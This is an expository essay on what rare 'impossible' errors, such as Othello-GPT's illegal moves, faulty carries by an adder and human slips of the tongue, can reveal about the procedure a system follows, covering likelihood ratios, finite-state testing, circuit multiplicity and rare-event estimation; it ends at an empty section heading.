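# Inferring a model's underlying algorithm from its rare impossible errors

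## Impossible errors and what they might reveal

An impossible error is an output that a system could never produce if it were correctly carrying out a given procedure on the right information. For example, two even numbers never add up to an odd total. If a machine with a long record of correct sums gave such a total, an observer would have reason to ask whether it had been adding at all. Researchers ask this about neural networks because nobody writes a network's internal steps by hand, and correct answers alone do not show how the network reached them.

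A procedure here is a set of steps that computes the answer from the features that determine it, for any input of a given kind. A model can also get answers right by surface imitation, which means following regularities in the training examples without computing what makes the answers right. The two can produce the same answers on thousands of ordinary inputs. A rare wrong answer is interesting because it may occur on an input where they would produce different answers.

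### An illegal move in Othello

Much of the research uses the board game Othello. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

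Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. In its best version, the move it rated most probable was illegal about once in ten thousand predictions. Suppose that such a network receives a game of two moves, Black on F4 and White on F3, and continues it with Black on G2. (This game is invented so that it is short enough to check by hand. Real errors tend to come later.) The middle of the board looks like this before Black's second move:

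| | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | | | |
| 3 | | | | White | |
| 4 | | Black | White | Black | |
| 5 | | White | Black | | |
| 6 | | | | | |

The only disc next to G2 is the white one on F3. The diagonal from G2 runs through F3, E4 and D5, all white, and then reaches an empty square. There is no black disc at the end of that line, so G2 traps nothing and is illegal. Black's legal moves were C5, D6, E3 and F2.

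The disc on E4 has changed colour twice, from white to black on the first move and back to white on the second. If it had stayed black, G2 would have been legal.

### How the network arrives at a move

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Othello-GPT's tokens are squares of the board, whereas a language model's are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next token. This makes that token more probable.

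Next-token training never labels a move as illegal, so the network can learn the rules only from which moves appear in the games. When those games consist of random legal moves, the network does best by spreading its probability evenly over the legal moves. Games between good players give a poorer signal of legality because bad moves are also scarce in them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-token training on such chess games does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

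The network also receives only the list of moves, never the board. The position of the discs is therefore hidden state, meaning facts that determine which outputs are allowed but are not written in the input. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that legality in Othello depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. Even whose turn it is can be hidden. The game lists that Cao, Hindupur and Ba used in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) don't mark a missed turn, so the same colour can move twice in a row without the list showing it.

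A programmer would handle this by updating a board after every move. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer cannot do this, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to work out the board for every point in the game in parallel. Researchers nevertheless commonly say that Othello-GPT updates an internal record of the board, then uses that record to predict the legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises.

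The model outputs only a table of probabilities, so a separate step has to pick a move. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11, or roughly 0.14 against 0.00002. Greedy decoding would never choose such an illegal move. Sampling would rarely choose any particular one, but there are about fifty illegal squares at each of nearly sixty turns, so at these probabilities it would make an illegal move in about one game in twenty. When Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 games, 115 contained at least one illegal move.

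### Five explanations for one bad move

At least five accounts fit the move to G2.

- The network never learned the rule. It may have a weaker one, for instance that a new disc must touch an opponent's disc, which G2 satisfies.
- It has the rule but has lost track of the board. If its internal record still shows E4 as black, G2 is the right answer to the wrong position.
- It has both the rule and the board, but something else outweighed them. Perhaps G2 followed F3 in a great many training games, and that association added more to the final probability than the rule took away.
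- The sampling step drew an improbable move. The network gave G2 a probability of one in 60,000, and it came up.
- It learned only which moves tend to follow which. There is no rule and no board inside, and sequences like this one usually went on to G2 or somewhere near it.

The first and last of these are easy to confuse. A network with a weaker rule still computes its answer from the position, but incorrectly, while one that has learned only sequences does not use the position at all.

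Nanda gives a reason to take the outweighed rule seriously in large language models. If such a model learns a world model, meaning an internal model of the process that generates its data, the world model is probably "just one circuit among many", and a prompt can easily cue a different circuit. The model would then violate a rule despite having a working world model.

### What "impossible" depends on

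An error is impossible only relative to a stated procedure, correct information and faultless execution. G2 is impossible for a player who applies the trapping rule to the true board without a mistake. Under each of the five explanations, one of these conditions fails. If the rule was missing or the model was only imitating surface patterns, the procedure was never there. If the model lost track of the board, its information was wrong. If a habit outweighed the rule or the draw was unlucky, execution failed somewhere between the rule and the move. An illegal move on its own therefore shows that some condition failed, but not which one.

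A claim that an output is impossible has to specify the procedure, because the same output can be routine under a different one. A system that follows the "touch an opponent's disc" rule executes it correctly when it outputs G2.

Psychologists and linguists had long distinguished similar kinds of error in people. A slip is a one-off failure to carry out a procedure the system has. A bug is a stable wrong or missing step in the procedure, which produces the same error on the same kind of input. The weaker Othello rule would be a bug, and the unlucky draw would be a slip. A lost board could be either, because the record of E4 might fail once, through some rare combination of moves, or it might fail whenever a disc changes colour twice. The difference between slips and bugs rests on the distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to compute, and performance, which is what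 it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired has performed poorly without losing any competence.

Balogh and Jelasity define a stricter property, soundness. A network and its decoding method are sound if they produce a legal next move after every valid list of moves that has a legal continuation. One illegal move after such a list refutes soundness, whatever its cause. Soundness depends on both the network and the decoding method, so the same network could be sound under greedy decoding and unsound under sampling.

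### Which rule the move breaks

Some illegal moves rule out more candidate algorithms than others. Cao and colleagues order illegal Othello moves by how much of the board one has to work out to detect them. Detecting a move to an occupied square takes very little, because discs never leave the board and any square already in the list of moves is therefore taken. Detecting a move like G2, to an empty square where no line closes, requires the colours along every line from that square. A network that plays a move that would have been legal for the other player may well represent the rule and the discs correctly and get only the turn wrong. A move to an occupied square is much harder to explain by a lost record of colours, since a square is occupied whatever the colour of its disc.

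Chess allows finer sorting of errors because its pieces move differently. Rooks move along rows and columns, bishops along diagonals, and queens along both. Kings move one square at a time. Knights move in an L shape and are the only pieces that can jump over others. Pawns move forward one square, or two on their first move, and capture diagonally. No move may leave the player's own king in check (under attack). Several of these studies use notation that gives only the starting and finishing squares, such as e2e4, so the type of piece is hidden state too.

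*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses these rules to classify illegal moves. If the piece on the starting square could not reach the finishing square even on an empty board, the network has probably lost track of which piece stands there. The paper treats a move through an occupied square as ambiguous, because the network has either lost track of the other pieces or lacks the rule that the path must be clear. Moves that leave the king in check are another category. They follow the rules for how the pieces move and are illegal only because the opponent could then capture the king.

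An earlier study, *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020), checked the chess moves of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, piece by piece. It attributed a difference between bishops and rooks to the bishop's move being a more complex pattern to infer, because it changes both row and column. That may be right, but it assumes that the errors come from a badly learned rule, when they could also come from losing track of where the bishops stand.

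### Why a tester needs to know the cause

Someone testing an AI system has tried it on a limited set of inputs and wants to know what it will do on others. The five explanations predict different failures on those other inputs.

| Explanation | Where more illegal moves should appear | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rule never learned | Wherever the weaker rule allows a move that the real one forbids | Build such positions on purpose |
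| Board lost | Where the position is hard to reconstruct, for example after many changes of colour | Reach the same position by a simpler list of moves |
| Rule outweighed | Where the input strongly cues a habit | Remove the cue and keep the position |
| Improbable draw | Anywhere, at a rate that the probabilities fix | Switch to greedy decoding |
| Only sequences learned | On games unlike those in training | Start from unusual but legal openings |

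Most of these tests involve finding an input on which two candidate procedures give different answers. How much an error matters in practice depends on its cause. If the cause is an improbable draw during sampling, greedy decoding removes the problem. If the network has learned only sequences, its high score on ordinary games is a poor guide to how it will perform on unfamiliar ones. Balogh and Jelasity found reason for this concern in chess networks whose moves were legal 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. None was sound, and one that had looked robust broke the rules more often under attack when its games opened with longer runs of random legal moves.

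Behavioural tests can also rule out explanations, though usually fewer than one would like. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the network still almost never made an error on the full set of test games. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but the network could still have relied on shorter patterns that recur whatever the opening.

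The timing of errors is also suggestive but limited evidence. In *othello gpt 0*, alfredclwong (2025) trained a network on a 6×6 board and found that its most probable move was always legal for the first 11 moves and least often legal at the 27th. The author suggests this is probably because the network's internal board grows less accurate as the game goes on. The pattern fits that explanation well, but late positions are also more varied than openings, so a network that had learned only move sequences would make more errors there too.

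For this reason, many researchers also look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the contents of a square, from a network's internal activity. Researchers can test the lost-board explanation directly by using a probe to read the board at the moment of the illegal move and checking whether the move would be legal there. Balogh and Jelasity did this with illegal moves from games in which an opponent had chosen its moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. Even so, for the networks with the largest training sets, fewer than a fifth of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read.

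That counts against a lost board only if the network uses the information the probe reads. Nanda warns that a probe can pick up a by-product that plays no part in choosing the move. A causal intervention can test for this by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the G2 case, an experimenter would rewrite the internal record of E4 from black to white and check whether the probability of G2 drops sharply. Li and colleagues altered single discs this way, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

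Testing the outweighed rule requires intervening on circuits, which are groups of connected components in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as registering that a square is empty. If a circuit for some habit raised G2 above the legal moves, switching off that circuit should bring a legal move back to the top. If G2 stays on top, the habit was not the cause.

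## What errors can and cannot identify in theory

An error is evidence for one procedure over another only if one of them made it more probable. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

P(errors | procedure A) / P(errors | procedure B)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of these particular errors if the system runs procedure A, divided by their probability if it runs procedure B. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, or how many times more plausible A seemed than B beforehand, gives the odds after seeing the errors. If the errors were fifty times as probable under B, someone who had thought A a hundred times as plausible as B should still prefer A, but only by 2 to 1.

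People who can add still make mistakes, so one wrong total does not prove that a machine isn't adding. Any serious hypothesis about the machine's algorithm therefore needs both a procedure and a noise term, which describes how the execution of the procedure goes wrong. Without the noise term, an impossible error would have a probability of zero, and a single one would rule out the hypothesis.

An unrestricted noise term can explain any error. A defender of A can always reply that the machine adds properly and happened to slip on exactly these sums. That explanation makes the errors certain under A, but the defender could write it only after seeing them. A noise term fixed in advance has to divide its probability among all the errors it allows. If slips could occur on any combination of 1,000 test sums, and all combinations are equally likely, the one that occurs had a probability of only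 2^-1000. A usable noise term therefore has to specify how often slips happen, on which inputs, and what wrong answers they produce.

### Three adders

Suppose a machine adds pairs of random five-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, and is almost always right. Adder A carries correctly but slips at random, with the same small probability on every sum. Adder B works out the carry into each column from the two columns immediately to its right and ignores anything further along. (B is invented, though researchers have found similar faults in small networks trained to add.)

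Two columns are usually enough to settle a carry. They are not enough when both total exactly 9, because the answer then depends on whether a carry enters them from further right. Adder B assumes that none does. Here is what happens with 42,347 + 31,655:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| True carry in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
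| B's carry in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Correct answer | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B's answer | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A double-nine sum is one where a carry enters two neighbouring columns that each total 9. Two random digits total 10 or more with probability 0.45 and exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The chance that a given column totals 10 or more and the next two to its left each total 9 is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. This three-column run can start in the units, tens or hundreds column, and no sum can contain two such runs, so double-nine sums make up 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135, or 1.35 per cent, of all sums.

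Suppose the machine makes an error on a double-nine sum. An error is certain to fall on such a sum under B, but has only a 0.0135 probability of doing so under A, where errors can fall on any sum. The error therefore favours B by 1 / 0.0135, or about 74 to 1, and two such errors favour it by about 5,500 to 1. Someone who initially thought B a hundred times less plausible than A would still lean slightly towards A after one error, but would favour B by about 55 to 1 after two.

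Those figures use only the location of the errors, but correct answers are also evidence. B fails on every double-nine sum, so a single correct answer to such a sum refutes B, unless B also has a noise term that occasionally produces the right digit.

These ratios also depend heavily on how A makes errors. Suppose that A instead drops each carry with the same small probability. An average sum has about 2.4 carries and an average double-nine sum has 4, so a larger share of A's errors would be on double-nine sums. The ratio would fall to about 45 to 1 for one error and about 2,000 to 1 for two. If A dropped only carries that had to pass through two 9s, the location of its errors would not distinguish it from B. The two models would differ only in that A sometimes gets such sums right.

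Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the errors are independent. With greedy decoding, a network always gives the same answer to the same sum, so repeating a sum adds no evidence. Random slips in such a network can only be errors scattered over different sums with no pattern.

Adder C imitates surface patterns instead of carrying, and its training data happened to contain very few double-nine sums. It therefore fails on the same sums as B, for a different reason. An error has the same probability of falling on those sums under B and C, so the location of errors gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, however many errors accumulate.

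The wrong digit can still distinguish B from C. In the sum above, B must produce a 3 in the thousands column. If C were equally likely to produce any of the nine wrong digits, each error with B's digit would favour B by 9 to 1, and three would favour it by 729 to 1. But C's errors may well be less random. 3 is the correct digit in about half of all sums with a 2 and a 1 in the thousands column, so an imitator might easily produce it here. If C's wrong digit were 3 half the time, each error would favour B by only 2 to 1, and ten errors would be needed to reach 1,000 to 1.

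### Diagnostic inputs

A tester who controls the training data can better separate B from C by making another kind of sum equally rare. One example is "double-eight" sums, in which a carry enters the first of two adjacent columns that each total 8. The carry stops at the first 8, so B gets these sums right without having seen any, while C should get them wrong.

| Kind of sum | Adder A | Adder B | Adder C |
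|---|---|---|---|
| Double-nine, scarce in training | Right, apart from rare slips | Always wrong, by one predictable digit | Usually wrong, and the digit may vary |
| Double-eight, made equally scarce | Right, apart from rare slips | Right | Usually wrong |

Adding double-nine sums to the training data would be a weaker test. C's errors should disappear, but B's might too, because a network that had been running B's procedure could learn a better one from the new examples.

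Double-nine sums distinguish A from B because the two procedures give different answers to them. Double-eight sums distinguish B from C. Random testing produces a double-nine sum about once in 74 tries, but a tester can write one by hand for every try.

If the tester tries only double-nine sums, every error will fall on one whatever the machine is doing, so an error's location can't help distinguish A from B, but whether the machine fails can. With a slip rate of 1 in 10,000, A would fail on a given double-nine sum with that probability, while B would certainly fail. One failure on a sum chosen in advance therefore favours B by 10,000 to 1, a far larger ratio than one failure met at random gives.

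### Machines whose states nobody can see

All this assumes that somebody has thought of A, B and C. Without a list of candidates, no finite experiment can identify a sequential machine, which has a finite number of internal states and responds to each input by producing an output and moving to another state. Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some different machine would have produced the same results.

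Adders make good examples, if one thinks of them as reading the columns from right to left. A correct adder has two states, "carry" and "no carry". Adder B has three, because it treats a fresh carry differently from one that has already passed through a 9. A relative of B that loses the carry only at the fiftieth 9 has 51 states and is right on every sum of up to fifty columns. However long the tests are, some relative of this kind passes them all. (The philosopher Saul Kripke later raised a similar puzzle about what makes a person's past sums instances of one rule rather than another.)

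Without an upper limit on the number of states, a tester can never be sure of having explored everything the machine does, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. With a limit of K states, the machine can get to any reachable state in fewer than K steps.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this into a method. It tests whether a machine with at most *m* states behaves identically to a known machine with *n* states. The test sequences first cover every transition of the known machine. After each transition, the tester checks which state the other machine is in by applying inputs that distinguish every pair of states, both immediately and after every possible run of up to *m* − *n* further inputs. Chow proved that if the two machines agree on this finite set of tests, they respond identically to every input sequence.

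The correct adder has two states (*n* = 2). A tester who assumes that the machine has at most two states needs sums of no more than three columns: a column that totals 10 or more, a column with any digits, and a column of zeros to reveal whether a carry is left over. Adder B passes all of these tests. A tester who allows for three states has to insert another column, and the sum 0995 + 0005 then shows that B is wrong, because it answers 0 instead of 1,000.

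B's fault resembles what Chow calls a transfer error, in which a machine gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. At the second 9, B still writes the correct digit but has already lost the carry, so the error shows only in the next column. Tests that run through every transition once can miss such faults. An error in the recorded Othello board could stay hidden in a similar way, since a disc recorded in the wrong colour has no visible effect until the legality of a move depends on it.

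The number of tests needed for the guarantee rises steeply with the limit. Each extra state allowed multiplies the largest part of the test set by the number of possible inputs. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, Chow needed about 400 test sequences, assuming that the correct version had no more states than the design. Allowing for three more would have multiplied the largest part by 18³, or 5,832. The limit is also a guess, since the tester has to set it by judgement. Peleska (2008) points out in a tutorial on the theorem that hardware always imposes some limit, but that it is too large to use in any practical test of equivalence. The same is true of a neural network, which is a finite machine once it runs on a real computer.

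Even a complete test would identify only the machine's behaviour. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows two machines, one with two states and one with five, that no outside test can tell apart. Similarly, a table listing all ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers with their totals would pass every test that a correct five-digit adder passes, and would never make an error that revealed it was a table.

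### Representations that mimic each other

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they debated whether people store mental images in a form like pictures or like abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question, because any claim about a representation can be tested only together with a claim about the processes that use it. His proof divides a theory into three steps. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, changes that representation, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response.

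Take a function *f* that translates every representation in the first theory into one of a different kind, with an inverse *f*⁻¹ that translates it back. A rival theory can then use these steps, each read from right to left:

- E\* = *f* E
- T\* = *f* T *f*⁻¹
- D\* = D *f*⁻¹

Putting them together gives D *f*⁻¹ *f* T *f*⁻¹ *f* E. Each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* next to it, leaving D T E, so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. They can also predict the same reaction times if the rival carries out its steps fast enough to make up for the time spent on translation. Anderson works through an experiment in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps. Another stores statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles and updates them to match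 the rotation.

The proof requires the translation to preserve internal distinctions, so if the first theory gives two stimuli different representations, the rival must too. Adder B breaks this condition relative to a correct adder, because after two 9s it is in the same state whether or not a carry entered them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think B is indistinguishable from a correct adder. Hayes-Roth (1978) made a related objection in *Distinguishing theories of representation*. He denied that the theorem supported the conclusion about behavioural data, and said that one of the argument's fallacies was to assume that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. His objection seems right for theories that lose different information, which are the ones errors are good for telling apart.

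Anderson allowed that parsimony, efficiency or physiological evidence might decide where behaviour could not. Errors can help with parsimony. Two adders, one working in decimal and the other in binary, give identical totals as long as neither fails. If each loses a single carry, the binary adder's total is too low by a power of two, such as 1,024, and the decimal adder's by a power of ten. The answer 73,002 in the earlier example is too low by exactly 1,000, so one lost decimal carry would explain it. A binary adder could make the same mistake, but only through a much more contrived fault.

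### Whether the inside gives a single answer

Researchers can read and change every internal value in a neural network, which gives them better evidence than the physiological evidence available in the 1970s. Recent work shows that even this evidence does not always lead to a single explanation.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The network was small enough to check exhaustively, and they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also proposed two algorithms for XOR and looked for each inside the network. Both passed causal intervention tests perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the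 neurons.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so the behaviour puts few constraints on the explanation. When the same researchers trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. The number rose when they made the networks larger.

In language models too, different sets of neurons can sometimes produce the same change in behavior. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar but which first requires identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. He copied activity from the first-step question into 12 selected neurons. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with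 no neuron in common could each produce the change alone.

Such alternatives were more common where the model had been less confident (13 of 15 cases) than where it had been more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz treats this as exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If the pattern holds, it complicates the study of rare errors, because many of them probably occur where the right and wrong answers are nearly tied.

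The same study shows that a causal intervention can wrongly suggest that neurons hold a particular fact. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had been supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all of these questions.

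Different circuits may carry out the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens had been in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, yet each worked on the other's tokens, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. If the models had handled rare tokens by a separate method, as a critic might suspect adder C does with rare inputs, this test should have revealed it. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that copied from the prompt and another that used a memorised table, and their method detected the difference.

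Others have found less agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some very different ones are bound to produce nearly the same output, which is enough to preserve the model's decision when it has some margin.

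Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a network will always have several. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. That view suits the study of errors fairly well. Two proposed circuits that both lose a carry at the second 9 predict the same wrong totals, so a tester need not choose between them. Variety is a problem when two explanations fit all the observations so far but disagree about new inputs.

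### How many trials a rare error demands

If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability that it completes *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials with no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. For example, if a new operation has succeeded in all of its first 30 patients, its failure rate could still be about 10 per cent.

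Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. Ten thousand trials are not enough, because a machine with exactly that rate would complete them without an error 37 per cent of the time. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10 per cent takes nearly 400 errors, or close to four million trials.

When no errors have been observed, the estimated error rate also depends on the choice of prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After 30,000 trials without an error, a uniform prior gives an expected error rate of about 1 in 30,000, and another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. They recommend using whatever real information is available. They also warn that a cautious upper bound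 can backfire when later calculations treat it as an estimate.

Rarer errors are more informative but harder to find. Consider a version of adder B that looks at four columns instead of two. It fails on five-digit numbers only when the units total 10 or more and every other column totals 9, which happens in about one random sum in 22,000. One error on such a sum would favour this version over adder A by 22,000 to 1, but it would take about 67,000 random sums to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

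Searching for failures is much faster, but the errors it finds show only that their frequency is not zero. An opponent who steers a chess network towards illegal moves chooses positions that are likely to produce them. To turn those failures into a rate, one has to know how often such positions come up in ordinary play. The equivalent frequency is easy to find for the adders, since double-nine sums make up 1.35 per cent of random sums, but the probability of a particular input to a language model is often unknown.

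Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study this problem for small transformers. They estimate how often a random input makes a specified token the model's top choice, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Methods that search through inputs can correct for their bias only if the exact probability of each input is known. For the rarest tokens, these methods often find no input that makes the token the top choice, so they return an estimate of zero.

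Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides the rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million could become six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. They apply this to the network's internal activity instead of its text. This avoids the need for input probabilities, but the estimate is only as accurate as their statistical model of normal activity. An older method in the comparison tends to overestimate, which they think may suit an audit for catastrophic risks.

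Sampling creates a separate kind of rarity, because the same input can lead to many outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a particular output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is easy to calculate. The probability of a wrong answer is harder to calculate, because a wrong answer can usually take an enormous number of forms. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. An ideal guide to where the failures lie would require knowing μ before the first token, but μ is what the researcher wants to find. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a rougher guide. They read signals from the model's internal activity partway through an output and draw more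 samples from the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in failure. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

Board games avoid most of this difficulty. In Othello, the exact chance of an illegal move in a given position is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to the illegal squares, so no sampling is needed.

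## What psychologists have inferred from human errors

Researchers can read the exact probability of an illegal move from an Othello network, but they can't read a person's chance of making an error this way. For most of the twentieth century, they also couldn't observe much of what happened inside a speaker's head. Psychologists and linguists therefore collected errors and inferred the procedure that produced them. Their critics usually responded by describing or building a different system that would make the same errors.

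### Slips of the tongue

Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, studied more than 600 slips that she and people she knew had noted down over three years. Speakers said "teep a cape" for "keep a tape" and "frish gotto" for "fish grotto". A sound can hardly move on its own unless the speaker's plan contains it as a separate item, so Fromkin used such slips to work out the units of the plan. In "frish gotto" the *r* has moved without the *g*, which suggests that *gr* is two items. The *ch* sound is physically a *t* that runs into a *sh*, but Fromkin found no English slip that split it. It moved whole, as in "chitty pilly" for "pretty chilly", and she concluded that speakers plan it as one sound.

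The evidence about the order of planning came from slips in which a neighbouring word adjusts to the error. "A current argument" became "an arrent curgument", and "an eating marathon" became "a meeting arathon". If the first speaker had settled on "a" before the *c* moved, the result would have been "a arrent curgument". The choice between "a" and "an" must therefore depend on the sounds as they stand after the exchange. One might suspect that the mouth simply avoids two vowels in a row, but English speakers say "America is" without trouble. Fromkin concluded that choosing the article is a step of its own. Her proposed order was roughly this:

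1. The speaker forms a meaning.
2. The speaker gives it a grammatical structure, with slots for the words.
3. The structure receives its intonation and main stress.
4. The speaker looks up the words and lines up their sounds in a short-term store, where sounds can change places.
5. Forms that depend on their neighbours, such as "a" and "an" or the plural ending, take their final shape.
6. The result becomes a series of commands to the muscles.

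This scheme puts stress at an earlier stage than the words because errors that move words leave the stress in place. For example, someone who meant to say "how bad things were" said "how things bad were", and the main stress did not move with "bad".

Each step works on the previous step's output, so after a slip at step 4, step 5 produces the correct article for the wrong word. An Othello network that had lost track of the board would err in the same way. Errors like these are informative because the rest of the procedure still works.

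Some slips are harder to interpret. One speaker turned "sing for the man" into "sig for the mang". Fromkin suggests that speakers may plan the *ng* sound as an *n* followed by a *g*, and that the *n* was misplaced here. She also allows that the speaker may just have kept the tongue position from "sing" when saying "man", while "sing" lost its nasal quality.

### Two levels of planning

Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, had about 3,400 errors to work with, most of them collected over three and a half years. He concentrated on exchanges, because when two parts of a sentence change places, the speaker must have had both in mind at once. The patterns differed with what moved:

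| | Whole words | Stems that leave their endings behind | Single sounds, between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "murder is a form of suicide" (for "suicide is a form of murder") | "She's already trunked two packs" | "burst of beadan" (for "beast of burden") |
| Exchanges counted | 97 | 46 | 119 |
| Both words the same part of speech | 87% | 35% | 19% |
| Both words in the same clause | 82% | 91% | 92% |

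Word exchanges also covered longer distances than sound exchanges. Among exchanges with at least one word between the swapped items, about half of the word exchanges had two or more words in between, compared with about a sixth of the sound exchanges.

Garrett concluded that these errors arise at two levels. At the first, the speaker assigns words to roles in the sentence, and words with similar roles can swap even when they end up far apart. At the second, the speaker puts words into their spoken order, so swaps depend on how close the words are and hardly at all on their part of speech. In "trunked two packs" the stems have swapped, but the endings *-ed* and *-s* have stayed in place. Garrett inferred that the endings are part of a grammatical frame into which the speaker inserts the stems.

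Bock and Levelt (1994) give an example of an error at the first level. If the two pronouns in "She was handing him some broccoli" swap roles, the result will be "He was handing her some broccoli", not "Him was handing she", because pronouns take their forms only after the roles are fixed.

Adjustments like "an arrent" are very regular. About 20 of Garrett's errors clearly needed one, and all of them had it. But 20 is a small sample, and a step that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure.

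### Stages that leak

Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found that misplaced sounds tended to create real words, and that speakers who used a wrong word often chose one that resembled the right word in both sound and meaning. If the stages were fully independent, the speaker would have finished choosing words before sounds changed places, so whether a slip formed a real word would not affect how likely it was. Dell and Reich proposed that information leaks between the stages.

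Gary Dell developed this in 1986 into a network in which words and sounds activate each other in both directions. Active sounds pass activation back to the words that contain them, so a slip that forms a real word gets extra support. This network still had slots for sounds and rules for filling them. In 1993, Dell, Juliano and Govindjee trained a network that had neither to produce words as sequences of sound features. Its errors had some of the properties that earlier theorists had attributed to rules and frames, but it produced only single words, so it doesn't explain how sounds change places between words.

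Speakers also learn new restrictions on sounds easily. In *Speech errors, phonotactic constraints, and implicit learning*, volunteers recited lists of syllables in four sessions on different days. In these lists, some consonants always came at the beginning of a syllable and others always at the end. The volunteers' slips followed the same restrictions. Errors that follow a pattern therefore don't necessarily come from a long-established rule of the language, because speakers can learn a pattern in a few sessions of practice.

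These replies weaken some of the original inferences more than others. The error "an arrent curgument" is still good evidence that the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound the speaker is about to say, whatever word the speaker first intended. As Anderson's argument about mental images would lead one to expect, it is much weaker evidence that a distinct rule-following stage makes the choice, because a network could learn to produce "an" before vowels without a separate step for articles.

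### What listeners miss

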